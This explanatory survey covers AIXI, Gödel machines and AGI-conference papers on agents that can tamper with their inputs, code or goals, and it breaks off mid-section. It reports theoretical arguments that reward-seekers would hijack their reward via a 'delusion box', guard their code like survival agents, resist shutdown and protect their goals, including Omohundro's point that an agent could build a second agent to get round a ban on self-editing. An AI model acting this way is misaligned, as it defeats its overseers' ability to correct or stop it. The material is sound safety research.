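# Universal AI and AIXI research at the AGI conferences, 2008 to 2016

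## AIXI, the Gödel machine and the AGI conferences

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns and plans as well as possible in any computable environment. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 and a book about it in 2005. Nobody can run AIXI, so its use is theoretical, as a perfect reward-seeker about which researchers can prove results. The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber first described in 2003, is a related ideal, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

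From 2008 to 2016, a fairly small group of researchers worked on these designs at the conferences on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI), a series for people who want to build machines with intelligence as broad as a human's. Some asked what an agent like AIXI would do if it could tamper with its inputs, code or goal. The answers depend on easily overlooked details of the agent's definition, such as where the reward comes from and what the agent can change.

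### The loop and the universal prior

The set-up comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. In each cycle $k$, the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment sends back an observation $o_k$ (such as a camera image) and a numerical reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to a next action. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over a lifetime of $m$ cycles.

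AIXI starts without knowing how its environment works, so it has to learn as well as plan. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each candidate is a program $q$ that takes actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Before any evidence comes in, the candidate has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing $q$ by flipping a coin for each bit. The weighting is called the universal prior and goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most. No candidate starts at zero, however, so enough evidence can still favor one that was unlikely at first.

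The resulting probabilities may sum to less than 1 because some programs stop printing partway. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, though their mathematics doesn't depend on this interpretation.

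### The equation

Hutter's simplest version of AIXI fits on one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, print exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. Some of those observations and rewards have already occurred, so any program that fails to reproduce them is excluded, and this elimination is all the learning that AIXI does. The remaining weights no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number to correct this would not change which action AIXI chooses.

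The expression in square brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The sums in front of it average over what the agent might observe, which it can't control, and the maximums pick its best action. Sums and maximums alternate because the agent will see $o_k$ and $r_k$ before it must choose $a_{k+1}$. A chess program searches its game tree in much the same way, except that AIXI averages over possible worlds instead of facing an opponent. The $\arg\max$ at the far left returns the first action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives an observation and a reward, and repeats the calculation.

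For example, suppose there are only two programs, of 3 and 5 bits, and the agent can do A or B.

| Environment | Length | Weight | Belief | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Complex | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives the simple program a probability of 0.8 and the complex program 0.2. With only one cycle, A has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and B has 0.2, so AIXI chooses A. If there is a second cycle and A produced a reward of 0 in the first, AIXI rules out the simple program, which predicted a reward of 1. The complex program then has a probability of 1, which makes the expected reward 0 for A and 1 for B, so AIXI chooses B.

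AIXI still opens with A when it plans both cycles in advance. Starting with A has an expected total of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 points, because even in the complex world the agent recovers on its second turn. Starting with B has an expected total of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 points. However, if the world is the complex one, AIXI ends with 1 point, while an agent that opened with B would have 2.

### Why nobody can run it

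The sum over programs has infinitely many terms, but the main obstacle is that nobody can say for certain which programs belong in it. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether a program will eventually produce an output or run forever.

Incomputability comes in degrees, though. Hutter had described AIXI as limit-computable, which means that some procedure produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, without indicating when they have. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that the version of AIXI with an endless future and discounted rewards is not limit-computable under its standard definition. One reason is that it is hard to establish that two actions have exactly the same value, in which case the agent may take either, because estimates of the two values can keep getting closer forever. The other is that the standard definition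 of value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. The paper's bounds do not settle whether AIXI is limit-computable for the finite lifetime in the equation above.

They also found a way to make the agent limit-computable, even with an infinite horizon. It chooses an action within a small margin of the best and computes value recursively, one step at a time. They argue that an ideal that is not limit-computable would be useless as a guide to practical research.

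Practical research needed something much smaller than AIXI. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) defined AIXItl, which limits program length to $l$ and computing time to $t$ per cycle and beats any other agent under the same limits, but it was still too slow to be practical. In 2008, Sergey Pankov proposed sampling programs at random in proportion to their weights. In 2010 and 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues presented MC-AIXI-CTW, which replaces the set of all programs with models from data compression and the full search with the kind of sampled look-ahead that had worked in computer Go. The same agent learned tic-tac-toe, a toy form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. MC-AIXI-CTW keeps the form of AIXI's equation but gives up its universality, so theorems about AIXI do not automatically apply to it.

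### What is left of "optimal"

Hutter called AIXI optimal in several senses. He also called it complete, arguing that its definition leaves nothing open, whereas Bayesian statistics leaves the user to choose a prior. But AIXI still requires a choice of the machine $U$, because the length of a program depends on the language. In the toy case, a different $U$ could make the two programs 5 and 3 bits long, which would swap the agent's beliefs and make it start with B.

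The choice of $U$ hardly matters for pure prediction. Changing the machine changes program lengths by at most a constant, so a predictor with a poorly suited $U$ makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then catches up. The agent in the toy case also catches up, because either action reveals the truth. In other cases an agent might not catch up, because its actions determine what evidence it gets.

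Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average performance over time would approach the best possible in every computable environment. Orseau (2010) proved in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* that AIXI can fall short of this, and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. AIXI can fall short because it eventually stops exploring. If its beliefs imply that exploring isn't worthwhile, it doesn't explore, so it never gets the evidence that could correct those beliefs.

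Leike and Hutter showed how much harm a bad prior can do with what they call the dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however bad. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment and the usual mixture make the same predictions, so no observation counts against this environment. The agent could test it only by deviating, and it expects almost no reward after that.

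Suppose total lifetime reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold in the theorem is 0.1. Then about 91% of the agent's belief stays on the threatening environment, and the agent expects a reward of at most 0.09 from disobeying the policy. It therefore follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.1 from doing so. With such a prior, AIXI can spend its life pulling one mediocre lever on a row of slot machines. It can also copy a predictor that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

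Their indifference prior scrambles the actions so that every policy looks equally good to an agent with a finite lifetime. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds the Gödel prior, which stops AIXItl from acting at all.

The older optimality claims are also weak. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, because for any policy there is some computable environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival. AIXI also scores highest on the intelligence measure of Shane Legg and Hutter, which adds up an agent's performance across all environments, weighted by simplicity. But these weights also depend on $U$, and for some choice of $U$ a policy of doing nothing gets very close to the top score.

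The theorems show that bad machines exist, but not that ordinary programming languages are among them. These machines may be contrived, and a sensible $U$ may cause no such trouble, but "sensible" is hard to define. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. The dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. With a threshold of one in a thousand, it needs at most 10 extra bits to run the reference machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use.

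Forcing an agent to explore helps only partly. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp approaches the best achievable value on average over time, whatever the machine, but to do so it must take actions that it believes will lose a lot of reward or be dangerous. It can also meet this criterion by entering a trap, where it easily does as well as possible because nothing good can happen any more.

Two narrower claims still hold and are useful. One is that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, though not of those it never tries. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) states the other, that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. This is close to true by definition, but it is mostly enough for asking what a reward-maximiser would do with a chance to cheat, since that question is about an agent that does best by its own beliefs.

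### A machine that rewrites itself

AIXI updates its beliefs, but its equation stays fixed. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) instead describes a program that runs on a finite computer and can change any part of itself. The program has two parts that run in parallel. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including itself.

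The searcher works from a list of axioms. They describe the hardware, the initial program, the cost of each computation, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which gives the machine its goal. From these it generates pairs, each made of a candidate rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out the rewrite only if the proof establishes, for a moment $t_1$ in the near future, that

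$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite at } t_1) > u(\text{keep the current program and go on searching}).$$

The right-hand side, the value of continuing to search, includes every better rewrite that the searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes is worth more than waiting. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality, and it holds as long as the axioms are consistent. The proof doesn't need to give exact utilities. For example, to justify doubling the speed of a subroutine, it only has to show that the time saved over a long lifetime exceeds the brief time spent on the change.

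Under the same rule, the machine can replace its utility function only after proving that the replacement is good according to the current one. Schmidhuber adds that in some "uninteresting environments" the best move is to trigger a pleasure centre repeatedly, as fast as possible, and that the machine may then delete most of its own software, including its proof searcher.

AIXItl, by contrast, has a fixed proof searcher, which runs once, before the agent starts acting. The agent then runs up to $2^l$ programs in every cycle, or about $10^{30}$ for programs of 100 bits. A Gödel machine could in principle avoid this computation if it could prove that its shortcut was sound. It can also use any utility function its designers can write down, whereas AIXI only maximizes reward.

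The Gödel machine's main weakness is that it requires proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine will also miss improvements whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. That isn't very convincing, because engineers often adopt changes because they worked in a trial. His own earlier success-story algorithm also relied on trials, undoing self-modifications that had not been followed by faster reward.

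At the 2011 AGI conference Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described a virtual machine they had built to run a first Gödel machine written in self-referential code. They also used that work to refine the original concept, and showed that different ways of organising the proof search lead to a family of designs. The work was still unfinished two years later, when Steunebrink told Muehlhauser, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, that his system, Sleight, gave a program about 50 million chances a second to inspect itself on an ordinary desktop. Getting the system to reason about its own rules remained an open problem. He named Löb's theorem, which limits a formal system's ability to prove that its own proofs are reliable, as a possible obstacle. He also expected that people would have to raise these systems with tests and corrections, and doubted that anyone could just start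 one and wait.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, drops the requirement for proof. A language model edits the code of a programming agent, and the system tests each new version on coding tasks and archives the working ones as starting points for later versions. The system loses the guarantee that a change will help in the long run, because a good test score does not prove that it will.

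### Who presented what

This line of work was never the main subject of the AGI conferences. The first was held in Memphis in March 2008, and its paper list includes nothing by Hutter or Schmidhuber. AIXI appeared there in Pankov's paper on approximating it, one of 32 full-length papers. Most of the others covered cognitive architectures (designs for a whole mind, with modules for functions such as memory and perception), logic, or models of the brain. dblp's *AGI 2008* record lists Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", on the motives that advanced systems would tend to share, among the workshop papers.

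Hutter co-edited the proceedings of the 2009 conference and had two papers in them, both on the practical problem of summarizing an agent's experience. Reinforcement learning works well when an agent can describe its situation with a small set of states, but raw experience is one long, messy history, and human designers usually decide what to keep from it. *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (Hutter, 2009) proposed a formal criterion so that a machine could make this choice. The companion paper, *Feature Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Hutter, 2008), extended the criterion to states with many parts. Its example is a cleaning robot with two rooms, each of which gets dirty again after three days. The robot can't see the room it isn't in, so it needs to remember how long ago it cleaned each room, rather than only whether it was clean or dirty.

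Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks edited the 2011 volume, *Artificial General Intelligence*. The conference met at Google's headquarters and accepted 28 full and 26 short papers out of 103 submissions. Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of the founders of DeepMind, sat on the programme committee. According to dblp's *AGI 2011* listing, Schmidhuber wrote or co-wrote six papers, only one of them on the Gödel machine. The volume opens with two papers by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on agents that can alter themselves or their inputs. Daniel Dewey's "Learning What to Value" appears later, among the short papers.

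At the Oxford conference a year later, one of the six main paper sessions was on universal intelligence and three were on cognitive architectures, according to PhilEvents' *5th Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-12)*. Nick Bostrom gave a keynote on controlling superintelligence, and the organisers paired the meeting with the first conference on AGI safety and impacts.

### An agent outside its world

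In AIXI's equation, the agent and the environment are separate. The agent sends actions and receives observations and rewards, and the two interact in no other way. The environment cannot read the agent's code, damage its memory or slow down its computation, and the agent's actions cannot change the equation that selects them. The Gödel machine is somewhat more realistic because its axioms describe its own program, but the environment still affects it only through an input variable.

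Hutter recognized that a physical AIXI would raise new questions. He imagined one as the brain of Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO, with a reward based on its battery level, the state of its body and a teacher's evaluations. He asked whether it would take drugs, meaning hack its own reward system. He guessed "likely no", because it would lose too much later reward by dying early, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper on the delusion box. On the first page of *Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring described the idea that agents exist outside their environment as a "strong, unrealistic assumption", and they set out to study what happens without it.

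## Agents that can falsify their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau relaxed the assumption that an agent is separate from its world. They first let the agent rewrite its own observations, and then also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They worried that an agent could score highly without doing what its designers intended. For example, a robot rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles soon learns that turning in circles is the best policy. Their companion paper from the same conference concentrates on self-modification.

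### The delusion box

The model splits the environment into two parts, the inner environment and the delusion box. The inner environment is the world the designers care about. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent's senses. It represents any mechanism that lets the agent change its observations before receiving them, such as access to the hardware that issues its rewards.

Each action also has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The second, $a^e_t$, is an ordinary action in the inner environment, which responds with an observation $o^e_t$. The first, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on that observation, so what the agent receives is

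$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. The inner environment cannot access the program, so the agent has complete control of the box.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes the box as a formal version of wireheading, or gaining reward by subverting the reward signal instead of doing the task. The word comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could activate a wire to their brains' pleasure centers. As a remedy, Hibbard proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world. Everitt and Hutter reused the box as a "self-delusion function" in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

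### Four agents and what they do with the box

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that all plan the way AIXI does. The agents differ in their utility function, which assigns a number to each history, and in when that utility counts.

| Agent | Utility | When it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Equally over the next $m$ cycles |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when its observations show that it has reached the goal, otherwise 0 | Half as much for each cycle of delay |
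| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | Equally over the next $m$ cycles |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only at one moment, $m$ cycles ahead |

In the last row, $\rho(h)$ is the total prior weight of the environment programs consistent with the history $h$. This weight falls as observations rule programs out, so the agent does best by ruling out as many as it can.

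The reward-seeking agent can program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Whether it does so depends on $P$, its belief that a box exists, and on $r$, the reward per cycle that it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P\times 1$, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\,r+(1-P)\times 1$, which generously assumes that the agent would get the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box no later than when

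$$P>P\,r+(1-P),\quad\text{that is,}\quad P>\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

| Expected reward without the box, $r$ | The agent uses the box at the latest when $P$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that already receives a reward of 0.9 has less to gain, so its threshold is higher. But high reward is not much of a safeguard, because the agent may switch earlier. If it receives $r$ whether or not there is a box, and loses nothing when an attempt to use one fails, it will try the box as soon as $P$ is above 0.

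The argument assumes that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as needed. This is a substantial assumption because Orseau had shown a year earlier that AIXI can stop exploring too soon, and an agent with a bad enough prior might never find the box. The result applies to agents that have learned they can control their inputs.

The goal-seeking agent can use the box to produce the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If faking success takes one cycle and really succeeding takes five, faking is worth $P\times 1/2$, where $P$ is the probability the agent assigns to the fake working, and real success is worth 1/32. The agent therefore cheats once $P$ exceeds 1/16. It needs less evidence that the fake will work when the goal is harder.

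The prediction-seeking agent prefers a world that is easy to predict. With a universal prior, a predictor makes roughly as many errors as there are bits in the program it has to identify. If describing the true world takes 1,000 bits and all the worlds with a box have a combined weight of $2^{-20}$, the agent believes in the box after about 20 errors but could make about 1,000 errors learning the rest of the world. So it programs the box to print something predictable and stops learning.

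These two agents must replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world. The reward-seeking agent replaces only its reward and can still observe the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent's behavior to human drug use, but think the two blinded agents resemble drug users more closely.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no use for a box that runs a program the agent wrote itself. Once the agent knows the box is there, the program's output can't rule out any more hypotheses about the inner environment, and it hides observations that could. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Orseau says that knowledge can't be faked, because an agent already knows whatever it would put into the environment. Ring and Orseau formally claim only that the optimal version of this agent, which knows the true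 environment when it plans, "will not consistently use" the box. It may still use the box occasionally, and they only expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They called most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Hibbard also remarks that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs. The argument about reward is still convincing, because it relies on little more than the fact that 1 is the highest reward.

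### When reward-seeking becomes survival

So far the agents lose nothing by deluding themselves, because nothing can hurt them. In the second half of the paper, the agent's code is stored in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast outside computer runs whatever code is there. Each action now also includes a proposed next version of the code, and each observation includes the version the environment actually returns.

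For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its code is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. This agent isn't especially curious. In one example, choosing action 0 makes the environment delete the agent's code for one cycle and then restore it. Once the agent believes this strongly enough, it never tries action 0 again, even if the action has since become harmless.

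They then argue that the optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent in a special case where the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton". The simpleton always takes the same action, sets the box to output 0 and leaves itself in place. The original code sets the reward to 1 while it is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton replaces it. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the two agents have the same utility function. If the simpleton takes over after four of ten cycles, both agents score 4.

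The equivalence between the reward-seeking and survival agents requires more than a delusion box. The true observations, including the true reward, must fit into the part of the observation that the agent doesn't overwrite, so that it can still detect threats to its code. Both agents must know the environment and look equally far ahead. The box must also keep working, since an environment that could disable it would give the reward-seeking agent something besides its code to protect. The only program that can replace the agent's code must be one that earns nothing. If a slightly different program could take over and also set the reward to 1, the change would deprive the survival agent of all its utility without reducing the reward-seeking agent's.

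Ring and Orseau think that the result has a more general meaning and that the learning agent should behave identically in the limit. They don't prove this, and Orseau's earlier result on AIXI is a reason for doubt. It seems safe to draw the weaker conclusion that an agent that can give itself full reward for as long as it keeps running has a reason to keep running and no longer has a reason to do the task.

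The other agents face harder choices. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might pursue the real goal if that is less dangerous. A prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to stay alive, but it makes errors while gathering it. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because a simpleton learns nothing, but to be satisfied it must also go out and learn.

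### Is curiosity a good goal for AGI?

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to implement an AGI. According to AGI-11's *Prizes*, their two papers won the $1,000 2011 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize as steps toward connecting the mathematical theory with building real systems. Orseau developed the agent further that year in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* and described it as completely autonomous, with no need for a teacher.

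That autonomy is also the main problem. A reward at least lets people tell the agent what they want, even if it may later seize the signal. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such channel, and nothing in $-\rho(h)$ refers to human interests. It would value a harmful experiment as much as a harmless one that ruled out the same hypotheses. It would also have a reason to resist being shut down, since it can't learn once it is off. When Ring and Orseau say that this agent behaves as designed, they mean that it doesn't deceive itself, which says little about whether the design is desirable. Hibbard objected on more practical grounds that people want agents for many purposes and this utility function serves only one.

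Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity can itself produce power-seeking. They study Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that learns partly by predicting its own actions, and reinterpret one term in its objective as empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Given two regions with the same short-term reward, an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the one where it has more control. They warn that this preference could conflict with human interests.

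Their argument is purely theoretical, and it doesn't apply directly to Ring and Orseau's agent, because having control is different from gaining knowledge. An agent that fully understands its world may have a great deal of control and nothing left to learn. Still, a knowledge-seeking agent would often want control, since better instruments and more energy allow more experiments.

The 2011 agent also has a technical flaw, which is that it can mistake noise for information. Orseau admitted in the MIRI interview that it might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. Aslanides's *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a browser demonstration of agents like these, gives the formulas that explain why. Let $\xi(e)$ be the probability that the agent assigned to an observation $e$ before seeing it. Three versions of the agent have these utilities:

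$$u_{\text{Square}}=-\xi(e),\qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}=-\log_2\xi(e),\qquad u_{\text{KL}}=\text{Ent}(\text{beliefs before }e)-\text{Ent}(\text{beliefs after }e)$$

Ent is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first two versions value surprise, and the third values a reduction in uncertainty about which environment is true. The distinction matters little in a deterministic world, because every hypothesis makes definite predictions and any surprise rules some of them out. It matters more when the environment is random. For example, a screen might show one of 256 equally likely patterns in each cycle, next to a sealed box that holds one of two equally likely objects. Opening the box gives the Shannon agent 1 bit, once, while the screen gives it 8 bits in every cycle. An agent of the third kind gets 1 bit from the box and, once it knows that the screen is random, nothing from the screen.

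Noise also undermines the claim that the knowledge-seeking agent would avoid the delusion box. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent may avoid the box if programs in it can't generate random observations. If they can, the 2011 agent could use the box as its own source of noise, like a detuned television.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the flaw with the third kind of agent, which they named KL-KSA. They showed that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions leading to inescapable traps. Unlike AIXI, it also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. The repair should also close Hibbard's loophole, since random output from a known program carries no information about the inner environment, but the agent remains indifferent to people.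 It also can't always become certain of the truth. *AIXIjs* gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday, which no observation before then can refute.

### Missing probability as death

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a knowledge-seeking agent can also go wrong by mistaking the shortfall in a semimeasure, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, for knowledge. In the paper's example, there are two possible worlds and two actions. The first action produces an observation with probability 0.1, and that observation reveals which world is real. The second produces the same observation in both worlds, with probability 0.5. If an action produces no observation, the world ends. The entropy formula scores the first action at about 0.43 and the second at 0.5, so the agent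 picks the second, which teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 changes the scores to 1 and 0.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for that year's AGI conference, worked out what follows if the shortfall is the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die:

$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability of receiving $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$. If no observation or reward arrives, the agent has nothing to respond to and never acts again. They proved that for an agent that maximizes reward, dying in this sense is worth exactly as much as entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. The 0 follows from how AIXI adds up its rewards and isn't a value anyone chose.

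This has an odd consequence. In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward changes nothing, because all the options lose the same amount. Here death keeps its value of 0 while everything else moves. Take an agent that can either die now or live for ten more cycles:

| Reward per cycle of life | Value of living | Value of dying now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Live |
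| −0.5 | −5 | 0 | Die |
| −0.5, with death explicitly set at −1 per cycle | −5 | −10 | Live |

The theorems cover an agent that knows its environment and has an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If rewards are non-negative, the agent avoids that action, provided some other action has a value above 0. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes the fatal action. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if the designers scale rewards from 0 to 1, and the best if they scale them from −1 to 0.

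Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became a threat. They concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard. The tripwire could also fail if the agent had a delusion box, which would let it control its inputs. With rewards between −1 and 0, the agent could give itself a reward of 0 in every cycle. Death is also worth 0, so the agent would no longer have a reason to destroy itself.

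AIXI itself has to learn how dangerous its world is, and it does this badly. Suppose AIXI has a 10% chance of dying in each cycle, and it compares the true world with an otherwise identical one where it cannot die. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.9. If the odds started even, they are about 1 to 194 after 50 cycles. No observation can raise these odds, because only the agent's death would do so. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to 0 along the path it actually takes, whatever the real risk. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it has never jumped.

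The missing probability probably has nothing to do with death. It arises because no algorithm can filter out the programs that stop printing, which seems a poor guide to physical danger. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability and death tend to coincide. They extend AIXI from rewards to a broad class of utility functions, which makes the question unavoidable. If the missing probability represents death, designers must assign a utility to every history that ends, and that utility need not follow AIXI's rule that rewards stop.

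Their alternative is to treat the shortfall as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible futures and plans for the worst one, using the Choquet integral. When rewards are non-negative and include 0, the worst future is a reward of 0 forever, so this gives the same values as interpreting the shortfall as death.

The readings lead to different policies in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on. If ending means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3, so the cautious policy is better. If ending means ignorance, the worst that can follow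 is a reward of 1 per cycle, since this environment has no lower reward. Always choosing action 2 is then worth 4/3, so the risky policy is better.

The ignorance reading also reverses the suicidal agent's behavior. With rewards from −1 to 0, the worst future is −1 forever, so the agent avoids the end instead of seeking it, as in the last row of the table on living and dying. Wyeth and Hutter also found that values under the ignorance reading can be easier to approximate by computer. But they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify planning for the worst, and suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better than either reading.

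## Self-modifying agents and agents inside their environment

A survival agent's only goal is to guard its code. In a ten-minute talk at the first AGI conference, in 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that agents with almost any other goal would guard their own goals too. He later published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

### Why an agent would protect its goal

An agent that edits its own software can change everything it does afterwards. Judged by its current goal, the benefit of a faster algorithm and the harm from a small error in the goal both last forever. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them. An agent has a reason to keep its current goal, because it is more likely to achieve that goal if its future self still has it.

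Omohundro thought it was hopeless to forbid self-modification because a capable agent would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion to editing its own code, it could build a second agent to do the work, or add a new layer of software on top of the old code and edit that layer.

He allowed three exceptions, which all arise because a physical machine has to store its utility function somewhere:

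- The utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for the time its stored utility function has the value zero.
- The function might take up so much memory that the agent would gain by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- The agent might add a desire for costly revenge and show it to its opponents, who would then be afraid to harm it. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman.

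He called these cases odd, but the last is probably common among agents that deal with each other. For example, a trading partner might insist that an agent rewrite its code so that it has to complete the trade. AIXItl can't accept those terms, because none of its actions can alter its own program.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Omohundro's argument was informal. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, studied agents modelled on AIXI that can edit their own code. The environment can read the code but not change it. In their Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent a high payoff for turning itself into a simpleton that takes the same action forever. Ring and Orseau explain in their companion paper that self-modification introduced death into their models, because an agent that can edit its code can leave itself unable to pursue its utility function.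 They called such agents "mortal".

An agent that maximizes utility should accept the gambit if the offer is real, because it values choice only as a means to utility. But LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* warns that the agent may be wrong about the offer, and a simpleton can't do anything to recover. Suppose a reward-seeking agent expects a reward of 0.6 per cycle if it refuses, 1 per cycle forever if it accepts a real offer, and 0 forever if it accepts a false one. It accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 60% likely to be real.

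Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), summarizes the results for three of the other agents. The goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents modify themselves under pressure from the environment, and the survival agent never does. The goal-seeking agent accepts the change because an environment can make success depend on it. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends only on which hypotheses its history rules out, so it would agree to become a simpleton if the environment would then send it more revealing observations than it could have found unmodified. By the same reasoning, a prediction-seeking agent should accept if its world would then become easy to predict. The survival agent refuses because it would lose all its utility if its code changed.

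The knowledge-seeking agent had the best record with the delusion box, but an environment can still induce it to give up its intelligence by offering something in return. This doesn't refute Omohundro, because the agents that accept are pursuing their present goals, and the environment has arranged things so that giving up their intelligence serves those goals better.

### Actions that choose the next policy or goal

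In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan, Hutter and a fourth co-author turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and looked for the conditions under which it fails. They presented a shorter version at that year's AGI conference.

In their model, each action has two parts. One part, $\check a_t$, affects the world. The other part sets either the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will choose the next action or the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent will have next:

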